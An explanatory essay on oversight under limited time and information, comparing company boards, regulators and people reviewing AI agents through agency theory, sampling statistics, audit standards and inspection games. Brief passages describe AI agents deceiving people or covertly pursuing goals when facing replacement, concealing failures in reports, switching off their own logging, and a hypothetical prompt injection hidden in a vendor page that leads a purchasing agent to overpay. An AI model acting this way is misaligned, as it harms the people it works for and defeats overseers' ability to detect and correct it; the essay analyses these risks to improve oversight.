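# Oversight with limited time and information: boards, regulators and people reviewing AI agents

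## What do boards, regulators and people reviewing AI agents have in common?

Oversight means checking work that one party does for another, with the power to correct or stop it. Company boards oversee executives, regulators oversee firms, and people now oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. In all three settings, the overseer has far less time than a full check would take and gets much of its information from the party it oversees.

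A company director has to judge how the whole company is doing from the board pack, the papers that management prepares for each meeting. An inspector at a safety agency is responsible for thousands of sites and will visit few of them this year. A software developer has given an AI agent a coding task and is doing other work when a permission prompt appears, and the agent waits for a yes or no before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which is about the company's coding agent, describes how people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve after many such prompts.

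Each of these cases involves a principal, an overseer and an overseen party. The principal wants the work done and wants someone to check it. The overseer does the checking, and may be the principal or someone acting for the principal. The overseen party is the executive, firm or AI agent whose conduct the overseer checks. Economists call this party the "agent", which is easily confused with "AI agent". A board oversees executives for the shareholders, and an inspectorate oversees firms for the public. A developer reviewing an AI agent is usually both principal and overseer.

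### Agency costs and the value of a signal

The worry is an old one. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, would not watch over it with "the same anxious vigilance" as partners watching their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, put that passage at the head of the paper that gave economics its standard account of the problem. They consider a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service and hands over some power to decide. If both sides pursue their own interests, the decisions will sometimes differ from the ones the principal would have wanted. Jensen and Meckling call the resulting costs agency costs, and divide them into three:

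- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to limit the divergence. Budget limits, pay policies and operating rules count here, as well as watching.
- Bonding costs are what the overseen party spends to guarantee its own good conduct, or to ensure that the principal gets compensation if it misbehaves.
- The residual loss is the value that the principal still loses after both kinds of spending.

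Bonding explains why managers themselves would hire independent auditors to vouch for their accounts, because a manager whose figures nobody trusts raises money on worse terms. The residual loss matters more for judging overseers. Past some point, another hour of monitoring costs more than the harm it prevents. A sensible principal therefore stops looking while some misconduct remains, so one missed failure is, by itself, weak evidence that the overseer did a bad job.

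Full observation of someone's conduct is usually impossible or too expensive, so the practical question is what to do with imperfect evidence. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave an answer that he later restated in plainer form in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). Suppose the overseen party chooses a level of effort *e* that nobody else sees. The principal sees only a result, *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* stands for luck. Now a further signal *y* becomes available. It is worthless only if the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits in this way:

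*f*(*x*, *y* | *e*) = *g*(*x* | *e*) · *h*(*y* | *x*)

The last term contains no *e*, so once the result is known, each value of *y* is as likely under high effort as under low effort. Under the informativeness principle, the principal can use *y* to write a better contract in every other case. Noise in *y* makes it less useful, but not useless.

Holmström's example is burglary insurance. Whether a break-in happened is evidence about the precautions the householder took. If precautions have no effect on how much the burglars take once inside, the size of the loss adds no further evidence about them, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for the break-in and cover the rest in full. A signal can also help indirectly, by measuring luck. For example, a rival firm's profits are evidence of the state of the market, and so of how much of this firm's profit is due to its executives.

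For an overseer, the principle supports looking at even minor evidence. But reading a signal takes no time or effort in the model, whereas a director who studies one more appendix has to give up something else, so a signal can be useful and still not be worth the hour. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* (Dye and Sridharan, 2005) examines a setting where the overseen party must both produce a new project and announce honestly when it is ready. In that setting, whether a variable belonged in the contract depended on the severity of the control problem as well as on how informative the variable was. Tying rewards to a signal also encourages people to manipulate it. Holmström's lecture cites the bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales daily and tightened their goals until some of them opened accounts that customers had never asked for. Measured sales rose, and the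 bank eventually paid $185 million in penalties.

### Too little time, and borrowed information

Boards, regulators and people reviewing AI agents all lack time and depend on the party they oversee for information. These are separate problems, though people often confuse them. A director with a free month would still spend it reading papers that management wrote. Even if a developer had a complete and honest record of everything an AI agent did, it would be more than anyone could read. More staff would ease the shortage of time, but reducing the dependence requires a source of facts that the overseen party does not control.

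In his first job, Holmström saw how managers depend on the people they oversee for information. Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, had built a large planning model to help top management decide where to invest, and it sent him to the factories to collect the data. The people there were suspicious and wanted to know which numbers would win their own factory its share of the money, and the data came slowly. He concluded that the project was misguided, partly because factories could game the numbers, but also because he thought reasonable data would have been very hard to get even from factories with the best of intentions.

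Even an honest party can need oversight. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that competing incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. If both sides had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that brought a self-interested party into line. When their information differs, even a party that shares the principal's goals exactly can do something the principal would have forbidden.

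In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) identify three causes of the gap in knowledge between an AI agent and its supervisor. The agent works from a context window, the limited text it can take in at one time, which the supervisor has not seen. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights that nobody can yet read as reasons. And the supervisor usually gets an explanation written after the decision, with little or none of the reasoning that came before it. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that human experts pose a similar difficulty, because clients often hire a specialist for a skill they lack and so also lack the skill to check the work.

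People reviewing AI agents now face an acute shortage of time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can persist unnoticed long before reviewers miss any particular failure. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

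Limited time and limited information make each other worse. An overseer in a hurry reads the summary that the overseen party wrote and skips the underlying record.

### Three chances that multiply

Oversight stops a harm only if three things happen in a row. Someone has to look at the bad case, recognise it as bad, and act before the damage is done. The chance of success is the product of the three:

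chance of stopping the harm = coverage × recognition rate × chance of acting in time

Coverage is the share of cases the overseer looks at. The recognition rate is the chance that an overseer who looks at a bad case sees that it is bad. The last term is the chance that someone who has seen the problem acts effectively and in time.

An overseer who looks at 10% of cases, recognises half of the bad ones among them and acts in time on 80% of those stops only 4% of all bad cases (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.04). Out of 1,000 bad cases, the overseer sees 100, recognises 50 and stops 40. The other 960 go through, although none of the three rates looks alarming by itself.

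Perfect follow-up would raise the 4% only to 5%, and perfect recognition would raise it to 8%. Looking at every case with the same care would raise it to 40% but take ten times the hours. An overseer with fixed hours who looks at twice as many cases has half as long for each, and if that cuts the recognition rate from 50% to 25%, the overall figure stays at 4%.

Coverage in this formula must be the share of bad cases that the overseer looks at, which can differ from the share of all cases. If the overseen party steers attention away from the bad cases, so that the overseer looks at 10% of all cases but only 5% of the bad ones, the result drops from 4% to 2%. A good tip raises the result. The formula also counts only harms that someone catches, not those that never happen because the overseen party expects a check.

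*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses a shorter version for audits. An auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls, and spots a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time, has a 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% chance of finding any given defect. This figure does not account for when the defect is found, and a hypothetical case in the same book shows why timing needs its own term. A manufacturer lets an AI agent reorder supplies. One vendor's web page contains a hidden line of text instructing the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The reviewer may well see at once what is wrong with the orders, but the company has already placed them.

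The main weakness of permission prompts is that reviewers often fail to recognize danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test in which human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Every prompt reaches a person, so on paper all prompted actions are reviewed. The command also waits for an answer, so a developer who spots the danger can nearly always stop it. Boards and inspectorates tend to have more trouble with coverage and with acting in time, because they see only a small part of what they oversee and much of what they review has already happened.

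### Where the information comes from

Boards, regulators and people reviewing AI agents can all learn about a case from four sources: reports from the party they oversee, samples they pick and examine themselves, complaints from people affected by the conduct, and checkers hired for the purpose. In the table, a transcript is the record of what an AI agent saw, reasoned and did. An AI monitor is a model or classifier that checks an agent's actions or reasoning and can flag or block them.

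| Source | Board | Regulator | Person reviewing an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Board pack, management accounts | Filings, incidents that firms disclose | The agent's summary of its work, the text of a prompt |
| Samples | A plant visit, one contract read in full | Site inspections | A few transcripts read from start to finish |
| Complaints | Letters from staff or customers | Calls from workers or neighbours | Bug reports from users |
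| Hired checkers | External auditors | Outside inspection firms | AI monitors |

Reports take little effort to obtain and cover a great deal, but overseers who rely on them are fully subject to the dependence described above. The law tries to reduce this dependence. Kolt cites the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which a person acting for a principal must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want, including facts that person should have known. Kolt observes that this duty is awkward to apply to an AI agent because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what such a system "knows".

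Sampling frees the overseer from relying on what the other side chooses to show, but it takes the most time per case. Complaints take little of the overseer's time because other people do the looking, but they arrive unevenly. Holmström points out that unhappy customers write in more often than happy ones, that some had merely had a bad day, and that important customers may be too busy to write. Harm that nobody notices produces no complaints. Hired checkers add hours and skill, but their work also needs checking, and when management picks and pays the auditor, the overseer again depends partly on management.

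### Where the comparison with AI agents is weak

Much of the economics of oversight is about pay, because a good contract can replace monitoring. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. The chance of a $2,000 find is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if the miner shirks; otherwise the find is worth $500. Under a flat wage, the miner shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the $2,000 find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433 without any monitoring.

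An AI agent has no salary or career to lose. Some of the pressure can be put on the company that built it, which has revenue and a reputation, but this doesn't directly affect the agent. Kolt adds that pay would often not help anyway, because many failures of AI agents come from a lack of competence, not motivation. Darapaneni and colleagues reach a similar view using Jensen and Meckling's categories. In their account, an AI agent has no interests, but the residual loss remains because instructions are incomplete, the agent acts on material the principal never sees, and its steps stay hidden. Without incentive pay, principals have to rely on monitoring and built-in limits.

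Researchers disagree about the "no interests" part. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, say that the vocabulary of delegation applies to AI agents but the assumption of divergent interests does not. They refer instead to dispositions that have drifted from what the principal set. Rauba and colleagues think the full theory applies, and cite experiments in which models deceived people or covertly pursued goals of their own. Some of that evidence comes from simulations in which a model faced replacement or a conflict of goals, so it shows that such behavior can happen more than how often it does. The disagreement matters to overseers because a random sample will find its share of honest mistakes, but a party that is hiding something will put it where the overseer does not look.

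Speed and copying increase the scale of an agent's errors. As Darapaneni and colleagues put it, a clerk who misreads one page makes one bad order, while an agent repeats the error until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. Many copies of one model can also share a flaw at the same moment, more exactly than any group of executives does. Copying also makes it harder to tell who did what. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, asks which of two copies is the original and notes that the answer bears on accountability and trust. Foster also argues that a control that reacts only after a limit has been crossed may come too late if nobody can undo the action.

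Delegation between people also relies on a lot of shared background that nobody writes down. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and get a useful answer because the two share a profession and a workplace. An AI agent lacks that background, and a conversation may not change how it behaves afterwards. The paper's example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect confidential information or working relationships.

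People overseeing AI agents have some advantages over boards. Software can keep a complete transcript of an agent's work, while no board can review everything an executive types. Many models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before they answer or act, and an overseer may be able to read it. Mitchell and colleagues warn against relying on this too heavily, since the written reasoning does not always reflect what drove the action, and an agent's report can conceal a failure. A developer that understands a fault can also try to train it out of the model and give every copy the corrected version, which a board cannot do with executives. The person answering the permission prompt usually cannot retrain the model, and can only refuse the command, narrow the agent's permissions or rewrite its instructions.

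## How much can an overseer find by checking a sample?

A random sample gives an overseer a good picture of common faults but usually misses rare ones. How much it misses depends on the number of cases checked, the base rate (the share of all cases that are bad) and the recognition rate (the share of bad cases the reviewer recognizes when checking them). For example, suppose a company's AI agents complete 10,000 sessions in a week, each covering one task from the user's request to the agent's last action. In ten of those sessions, the agent did something seriously harmful, such as deleting customer data. A reviewer with time to read 300 transcripts picks them at random.

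### The chance of at least one find

Let *p* be the base rate and *n* the number of cases the reviewer checks. A case picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If the picks are independent, all *n* cases are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is bad is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 transcripts is harmful (*p* = 0.001) and the reviewer reads 300 at random each week (*n* = 300), the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful transcript is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. In roughly three weeks out of four, the reviewer would not open a harmful transcript.

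The formula treats every pick as a fresh draw from the full 10,000, but a sensible reviewer never reads the same transcript twice. To correct for this, imagine that the reviewer has already picked the 300, and place the ten harmful sessions among the 10,000 one at a time. The first lands outside the sample with probability 9,700/10,000, the second with probability 9,699/9,999, and so on down to 9,691/9,991. Multiplying the ten fractions gives the chance that the sample contains none of them. For *N* cases of which *k* are bad, the chance of at least one find is

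1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The result here is 26.3%, against 25.9% from the simpler formula. The size of the population hardly matters while the sample is a small part of it, so 300 reviews would do almost as well against ten million sessions with the same base rate.

The two formulas differ more for larger samples. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one problem, the reviewer would need 2,995 transcripts by the simpler formula and about 2,600 by the exact one. At ten minutes each, 300 transcripts take 50 hours to review and 2,600 take more than 430.

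Finding at least one harmful session is still a modest goal. A sample of 2,600 contains on average 2.6 of the ten harmful sessions, so about seven stay unread. The first find is useful mainly because the reviewer then knows to look for the rest.

### When the reviewer misses what is on the page

So far the reviewer has recognised every harmful session on sight. If the recognition rate is *d*, a randomly picked case is both bad and recognised with probability *pd*, and the chance of a find becomes

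1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If reviewers recognize a fault with probability *d* = 0.14, the chance of finding one drops from 26% to about 4%. This value is only illustrative. It is close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that human reviewers caught in Anthropic's test, but that test concerned single commands, not whole transcripts. For rare faults, the result depends almost entirely on the product *nd*, so 300 reviews at this recognition rate are about as likely to find a fault as 42 perfect ones.

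When the sample of *n* cases is a large part of the population of *N*, the chance of finding at least one bad case is close to 1 − (1 − *dn*/*N*)ᵏ, because each of the *k* bad cases has a chance *n*/*N* of entering the sample and a chance *d* of being recognised there.

| Transcripts read, out of 10,000 | Chance of a find, perfect recognition | Chance of a find, *d* = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 4% |
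| 1,000 | 65% | 13% |
| 2,600 | 95% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 78% |

A reviewer with this recognition rate who read all 10,000 transcripts would recognise on average 1.4 of the ten harmful sessions, and would have a 22% chance of finding none. A second reviewer who also read all 10,000 would reduce the chance of finding none to 5%, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Two people with the same training who read the same plausible explanation from the agent will tend to miss the same things.

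Auditors have long distinguished these two ways of failing. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, calls them sampling risk and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample differs from the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else. For example, an auditor may examine a misstatement and fail to recognise it, which can happen even when every item is checked. An auditor may also choose the wrong test. Confirming the customer debts recorded in a company's books will not reveal debts that the company never recorded. To find missing sales, an auditor has to start from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents. Likewise, a reviewer of AI agents who samples saved transcripts can't find a session that nobody saved.

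Software now lets auditors run some tests on every record. This removes sampling risk for those tests, but they can still fail to detect a fault. The PCAOB has amended its standards on this kind of analysis to make it less likely that auditors who use it will sign off without enough evidence (Federal Register, 2024).

### The rule of three

Suppose the reviewer reads 300 transcripts and finds nothing. The base rate could still be well above zero. To see how far, find the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

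(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean reviews, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is about 1%.

In a week of 10,000 sessions, 1% is 100 harmful ones, ten times the true number. The bound means that if the true rate were above 1%, a clean sample like this would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean, as people often assume, that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. That probability would also depend on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand.

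If a reviewer recognizes only a fraction *d* of the harmful sessions they read, a clean sample limits *pd*, the share of sessions that are harmful and would be recognized. The upper bound on *p*, the share that are harmful, is then 3/(*nd*). With *d* at 0.14, the bound is about 7%, or about 700 harmful sessions in the week. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean reviews if the reviewer recognized every harmful session, and over 21,000 if *d* were 0.14. A reviewer who does not know *d* cannot calculate the bound. One way to estimate *d* is to plant known bad cases among the transcripts and count how many the reviewer catches.

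AS 2315 gives the example of an auditor testing whether staff followed a control, such as getting a signature before making a payment. The auditor can tolerate failures in up to 5% of cases. If a sample of 60 contains no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true failure rate above 5% is acceptably low. This fits the rule, since three divided by 60 is 5%.

In the same example, two failures may be enough for the auditor to reject that conclusion, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. This is because a sample of 60 would have two or fewer failures about 42% of the time even if the true rate were 5%.

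### Common faults and rare disasters

Suppose the agent also leaves a minor bug in its code in 20% of the week's sessions. A sample of 300 will contain about 60 of these sessions. The reviewer's estimate will fall within about 4.5 percentage points of the true 20% in 95% of such samples, which is precise enough for most managers.

The same sample of 300 transcripts contains 0.3 harmful sessions on average, and no result from it can give an estimate close to the true rate. If the reviewer finds no harmful sessions, the estimated rate is zero. If the reviewer finds one, the estimate is one in 300, which is more than three times the true rate.

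The typical error of such an estimate, as a share of the rate itself, is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of transcripts sampled. This is about 12% for the minor bugs and about 180% for the harmful sessions. Reducing the error for the harmful sessions to 12% would require about 75,000 transcripts, or every session from seven and a half weeks.

This matters most when rare cases cause most of the loss. If each minor bug costs $100 and each harmful session costs $1 million, the week's 2,000 bugs cost $200,000 and its ten harmful sessions cost $10 million. Three samples in four would contain no harmful sessions, and the estimated total loss would be near $200,000, about 2% of the true figure. If a sample contained one harmful session, the estimate would be above $33 million. The weekly estimates would usually be low and occasionally spike, even if the underlying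 rate stayed the same.

### Deciding what is large enough to matter

Auditors face this problem with every large company, and they begin by narrowing their search to material misstatements, which are those that would matter to a reasonable investor. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11*, an earlier version of the present rule on materiality, uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The auditor has to express this threshold as a specific sum of money for the accounts as a whole.

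The auditor then sets a lower figure for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because several errors that are each harmless can add up to a material one. Some matters call for an even lower threshold. For example, a small payment to a director's relative may influence investors more than a large error in the value of inventory.

A materiality threshold means a sample can be much smaller, because it only has to rule out large errors. But this suits harms that can be measured in amounts. Under Auditing Standard No. 11, auditors stay alert for misstatements that matter only because of their nature, but the PCAOB accepts that designing procedures to detect them is ordinarily impractical. Many of the things a reviewer would most want to know about an AI agent also matter because of their nature. For example, a reviewer would want to know that an agent had switched off its own logging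 for a minute, even if this caused no loss that week.

### The audit risk model

Auditors also take into account the other defences that a misstatement has to get past. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides the risk into three parts:

- Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to material misstatement before any controls. A valuation that rests on guesswork has more of it than a bank balance.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent a misstatement or detect it in time.
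- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that exists.

The auditor can only assess the first two, which belong to the company, but can lower detection risk by doing more or better work. The appendix to AS 2315 turns this into a formula by splitting detection risk in two:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk the auditor will accept, IR is inherent risk, and CR is control risk. AP is the risk that broader tests, such as comparing this year's margins with last year's, miss a misstatement. TD is the risk the auditor can allow that the detailed sample also misses it.

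Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, puts inherent risk at the maximum of 1, expects the company's controls to miss half of such misstatements and expects the broader tests to miss 30%. Then TD = 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. With no controls or broader tests to rely on, TD would have to be 5%. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor needs 59 items to rule out a 5% error rate at a risk of 5%, but only 22 at a risk of 33%.

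The saving depends on the defences failing independently. If one skilfully forged invoice would fool the company's controls, the broader tests and the auditor, multiplying the three rates understates the danger. In the worst case, where every misstatement that gets past the strongest defence also gets past the others, the risk in this example is 30% rather than 5%. Similarly, if an AI monitor checks an AI agent's commands before a person samples them, a misleading description that gets a command past the monitor may also get it past the person.

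The formula also treats nonsampling risk as negligible, on the assumption that good planning and supervision can make it so. At a recognition rate of 0.14, nonsampling risk would be the largest term.

### Putting the sample where the risk is

Auditors seldom want every item in a set of accounts to have the same chance of being checked, as it would in a simple random sample. Under AS 2315, they check every item for which no sampling risk is acceptable, such as one large enough to exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. They can divide the rest into groups of similar items, or strata, and sample each group separately.

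Stratified sampling can greatly improve the chance of finding rare faults if the overseer knows something about where they occur. Suppose the agent could change live customer data in 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions, and eight of the ten harmful sessions are among these. A reviewer who spends all 300 reviews on that group has a 94% chance of finding at least one harmful session if they recognize every one they review, and about a 29% chance if *d* is 0.14. Keeping 50 of the reviews for the other 9,000 sessions lowers the 94% chance only to 90%.

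Those 50 reviews offer little protection if the reviewer has guessed wrong. If all ten harmful sessions are among the 9,000, the reviewer has about a 5% chance of finding at least one.

Monetary-unit sampling selects dollars instead of documents. To test $10 million of invoices with a sample of 300, the auditor numbers the dollars in order, picks a random starting point and then takes every 33,333rd dollar. The invoice containing each selected dollar goes into the sample. An invoice for $20,000 is 20 times as likely to be included as one for $1,000, and an invoice for $33,333 or more is certain to be. If none of the sampled invoices is overstated, the auditor can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that overstatements come to no more than about 1% of the total, or $100,000.

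The method is good at finding overstated amounts but poor at finding understated ones, because an invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value is only a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be, and an unrecorded invoice can't be selected at all. A reviewer of AI agents could similarly weight sessions, for instance by how much money or data the agent could reach. But transcripts don't have a recorded monetary value, so the reviewer would have to estimate what was at stake in each session, and the method would be only as good as those estimates.

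### Discovery sampling and acceptance sampling

When even one instance of a fault would be serious, such as a forged signature, auditors can use discovery sampling. They choose the lowest rate of the fault they want to detect and how confident they want to be of detecting it, then calculate the sample size. If the sample contains no instances, they conclude with that confidence that the fault is below the chosen rate. If they find one, they stop estimating and investigate. AS 2315 likewise calls for a broader response to fraud than to an honest error, because fraud raises doubts about the other records and the people who kept them.

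To have 95% confidence of catching a problem that occurs in ten of the week's 10,000 AI sessions, a reviewer needs to read the 2,600 transcripts calculated above. A discovery sample of only 300 gives the same confidence for a problem about ten times as common. Working this out beforehand at least prevents the reviewer from presenting a clean result as evidence about rare disasters.

Acceptance sampling comes from manufacturing, where a buyer has to accept or reject one batch, or "lot", after another. The buyer inspects a fixed number of items from each lot and accepts the lot if the number of defects does not exceed a set limit. The amount of inspection depends on the supplier's record. Under the US military's MIL-STD-105E, a classic standard of this kind, the buyer moves from normal to tightened inspection as soon as two lots fail within any five in a row, and returns to normal after five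 in a row pass. After ten in a row pass under normal inspection, the buyer may move to reduced inspection, with smaller samples, if some other conditions hold. If lots keep failing under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting them until the supplier has fixed the process.

These rules direct more inspection towards suppliers with poor records, and the prospect of lighter inspection may also encourage good conduct. But they respond only to the defects that inspectors see. Suppose the company treats each week's 10,000 sessions as a lot, ten sessions in every lot are harmful, and a week passes if the reviewer finds nothing in 300 transcripts. If the reviewer recognises every harmful session in the sample, the chance that at least two of the first five weeks fail is about 39%, and the chance that the first ten weeks all pass is about 5%. With *d* at 0.14, the chance of two failures in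 five weeks falls below 2%. The chance of ten straight passes rises to about 66%, which would give the company grounds to cut its checks after its agents had done serious harm 100 times.

### What a financial audit promises, and how often auditors fall short

Because of these limits, auditors promise less than many readers of accounts suppose. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires an auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This is a high but not absolute level of assurance, and the standard doesn't define it as a percentage. It covers the statements as a whole and only errors big enough to matter, so an auditor can do the job properly and still miss many small errors and occasionally a large one.

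The PCAOB in turn inspects auditors by sampling their work. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed the opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest figures, from inspections of parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. A global network firm belongs to an international group of accounting firms, and the Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers.

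| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US global network firms | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

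Rates vary widely among the six US network firms. Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives 2025 rates of 5% for both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. Audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB reports separately, did far worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025.

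None of these percentages estimates the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors mostly pick the audits they think are risky. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 of them for risk and 12 at random, and a team looking at particular topics chose the other four. They found three deficient audits, all among the 48 chosen for risk. By the clean-sample calculation, finding no deficient audits among the 12 is compatible with a deficiency rate as high as 22%, so the random sample leaves the firm's overall rate very uncertain. In one of the three deficient audits, the firm had tested revenue with too small a sample.

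A company's accounts can be correct even when the audit was deficient, and the inspectors did not classify the audit opinion as incorrect in any of the three deficient audits at Deloitte. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they have no direct access to the company's books or managers. They rely on the company's public disclosures and the files the auditor kept.

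The fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8% has drawn suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of so large a drop by chance at 1 in 14,000, and notes that the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests, while conceding that this is speculative, that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The odds also assume that the two years' samples are comparable, but the PCAOB warns that its mix of audits changes from year to year. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* reports a slight rise in findings abroad, though those inspections are not representative samples either.

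The published rates cannot settle the dispute, because a deficiency rate measures *pd*, not *p*. The figure would fall from 20% to 8% if the Big Four made 60% fewer serious errors, or if they made as many as before and the inspection reports recorded 60% fewer of them.

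## When does the chance of being checked change behaviour?

A check can do good even if it finds nothing. A firm that expects an inspector may repair a dangerous machine before anyone visits, and counts of the problems inspectors find leave out accidents prevented this way. Economists call this deterrence. Where it works, an overseer who checks only a few cases can improve conduct in all of them.

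### Becker's calculation

Becker (1968) asked in *Crime and punishment* how the public should fight crime if offenders weigh the drawbacks of a crime against its benefits. Spending on police and courts affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and the law sets the size and form of the punishment. A violation stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it) exceeds the expected gain.

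Suppose a violation brings the overseen party a gain *g* if nobody catches it. If somebody does, the party gets no gain and pays a penalty *P*. With a chance *q* of getting caught, the violation is worth on average

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qP*

Breaking a rule has a negative expected payoff whenever *q*, the chance of getting caught, is above *g*/(*g* + *P*), where *g* is the gain if the firm isn't caught and *P* is the net loss if it is. If a firm would save $10,000 by skipping a safety repair and would lose $90,000 if an inspector caught it, the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. Above that, the repair has the lower expected cost for every firm in this position, including the many that no inspector will visit.

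Inspectors catch a violation only if they visit the firm and recognise the violation, so *q* is coverage multiplied by the recognition rate. If they recognise half of the violations they look at, they have to visit 20% of firms to reach the 10% threshold. At the recognition rate of 0.14 used in the sampling examples, they have to visit 71%. If the recognition rate is below 0.10, even visiting every firm would not deter anyone.

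Raising the penalty to $190,000 halves the threshold to 5%, so very large fines could replace some checks, but only up to the amount the firm can pay. A firm worth $50,000 can pay no more than that, so its threshold stays at 17% even if the legal penalty is higher.

### The inspection game

Becker's calculation takes the chance of getting caught as given, but an inspector who can choose when to check will respond to how firms behave. The inspection game models the choices of both sides together. Let *c* be the inspector's cost of a check and *B* the value to the inspector of catching a violation. With *g* = 10, *P* = 90, *c* = 1 and *B* = 20, all in thousands of dollars, the payoffs are as follows.

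| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | Firm −90, inspector 19 | Firm 10, inspector 0 |
| Firm complies | Firm 0, inspector −1 | Firm 0, inspector 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the firm always complied, the inspector would do better not to check. The firm would then do better to violate, so the inspector would start checking and the firm would comply again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

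The firm is indifferent between violating and complying when (1 − *q*)*g* − *qP* = 0, so the inspector checks with probability

*q* = *g*/(*g* + *P*) = 10/100 = 10%

The inspector is indifferent between checking and staying at home when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of a check. If the firm violates with probability *v*, this means *vB* = *c*, so

*v* = *c*/*B* = 1/20 = 5%

The penalty *P* does not appear in the second formula, so raising it from 90 to 190 leaves the violation rate at 5%. It does cut the inspection rate from 10% to 5%. Among 1,000 firms, 50 violate in either case, but the inspector makes 50 checks instead of 100, which lowers inspection costs, and catches on average 2.5 violators instead of five.

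| Change from the starting case | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| Penalty rises from 90 to 190 | 5% | 5% |
| Gain from violating doubles to 20 | 18% | 5% |
| Cost of a check halves to 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Value of a catch doubles to 40 | 10% | 2.5% |
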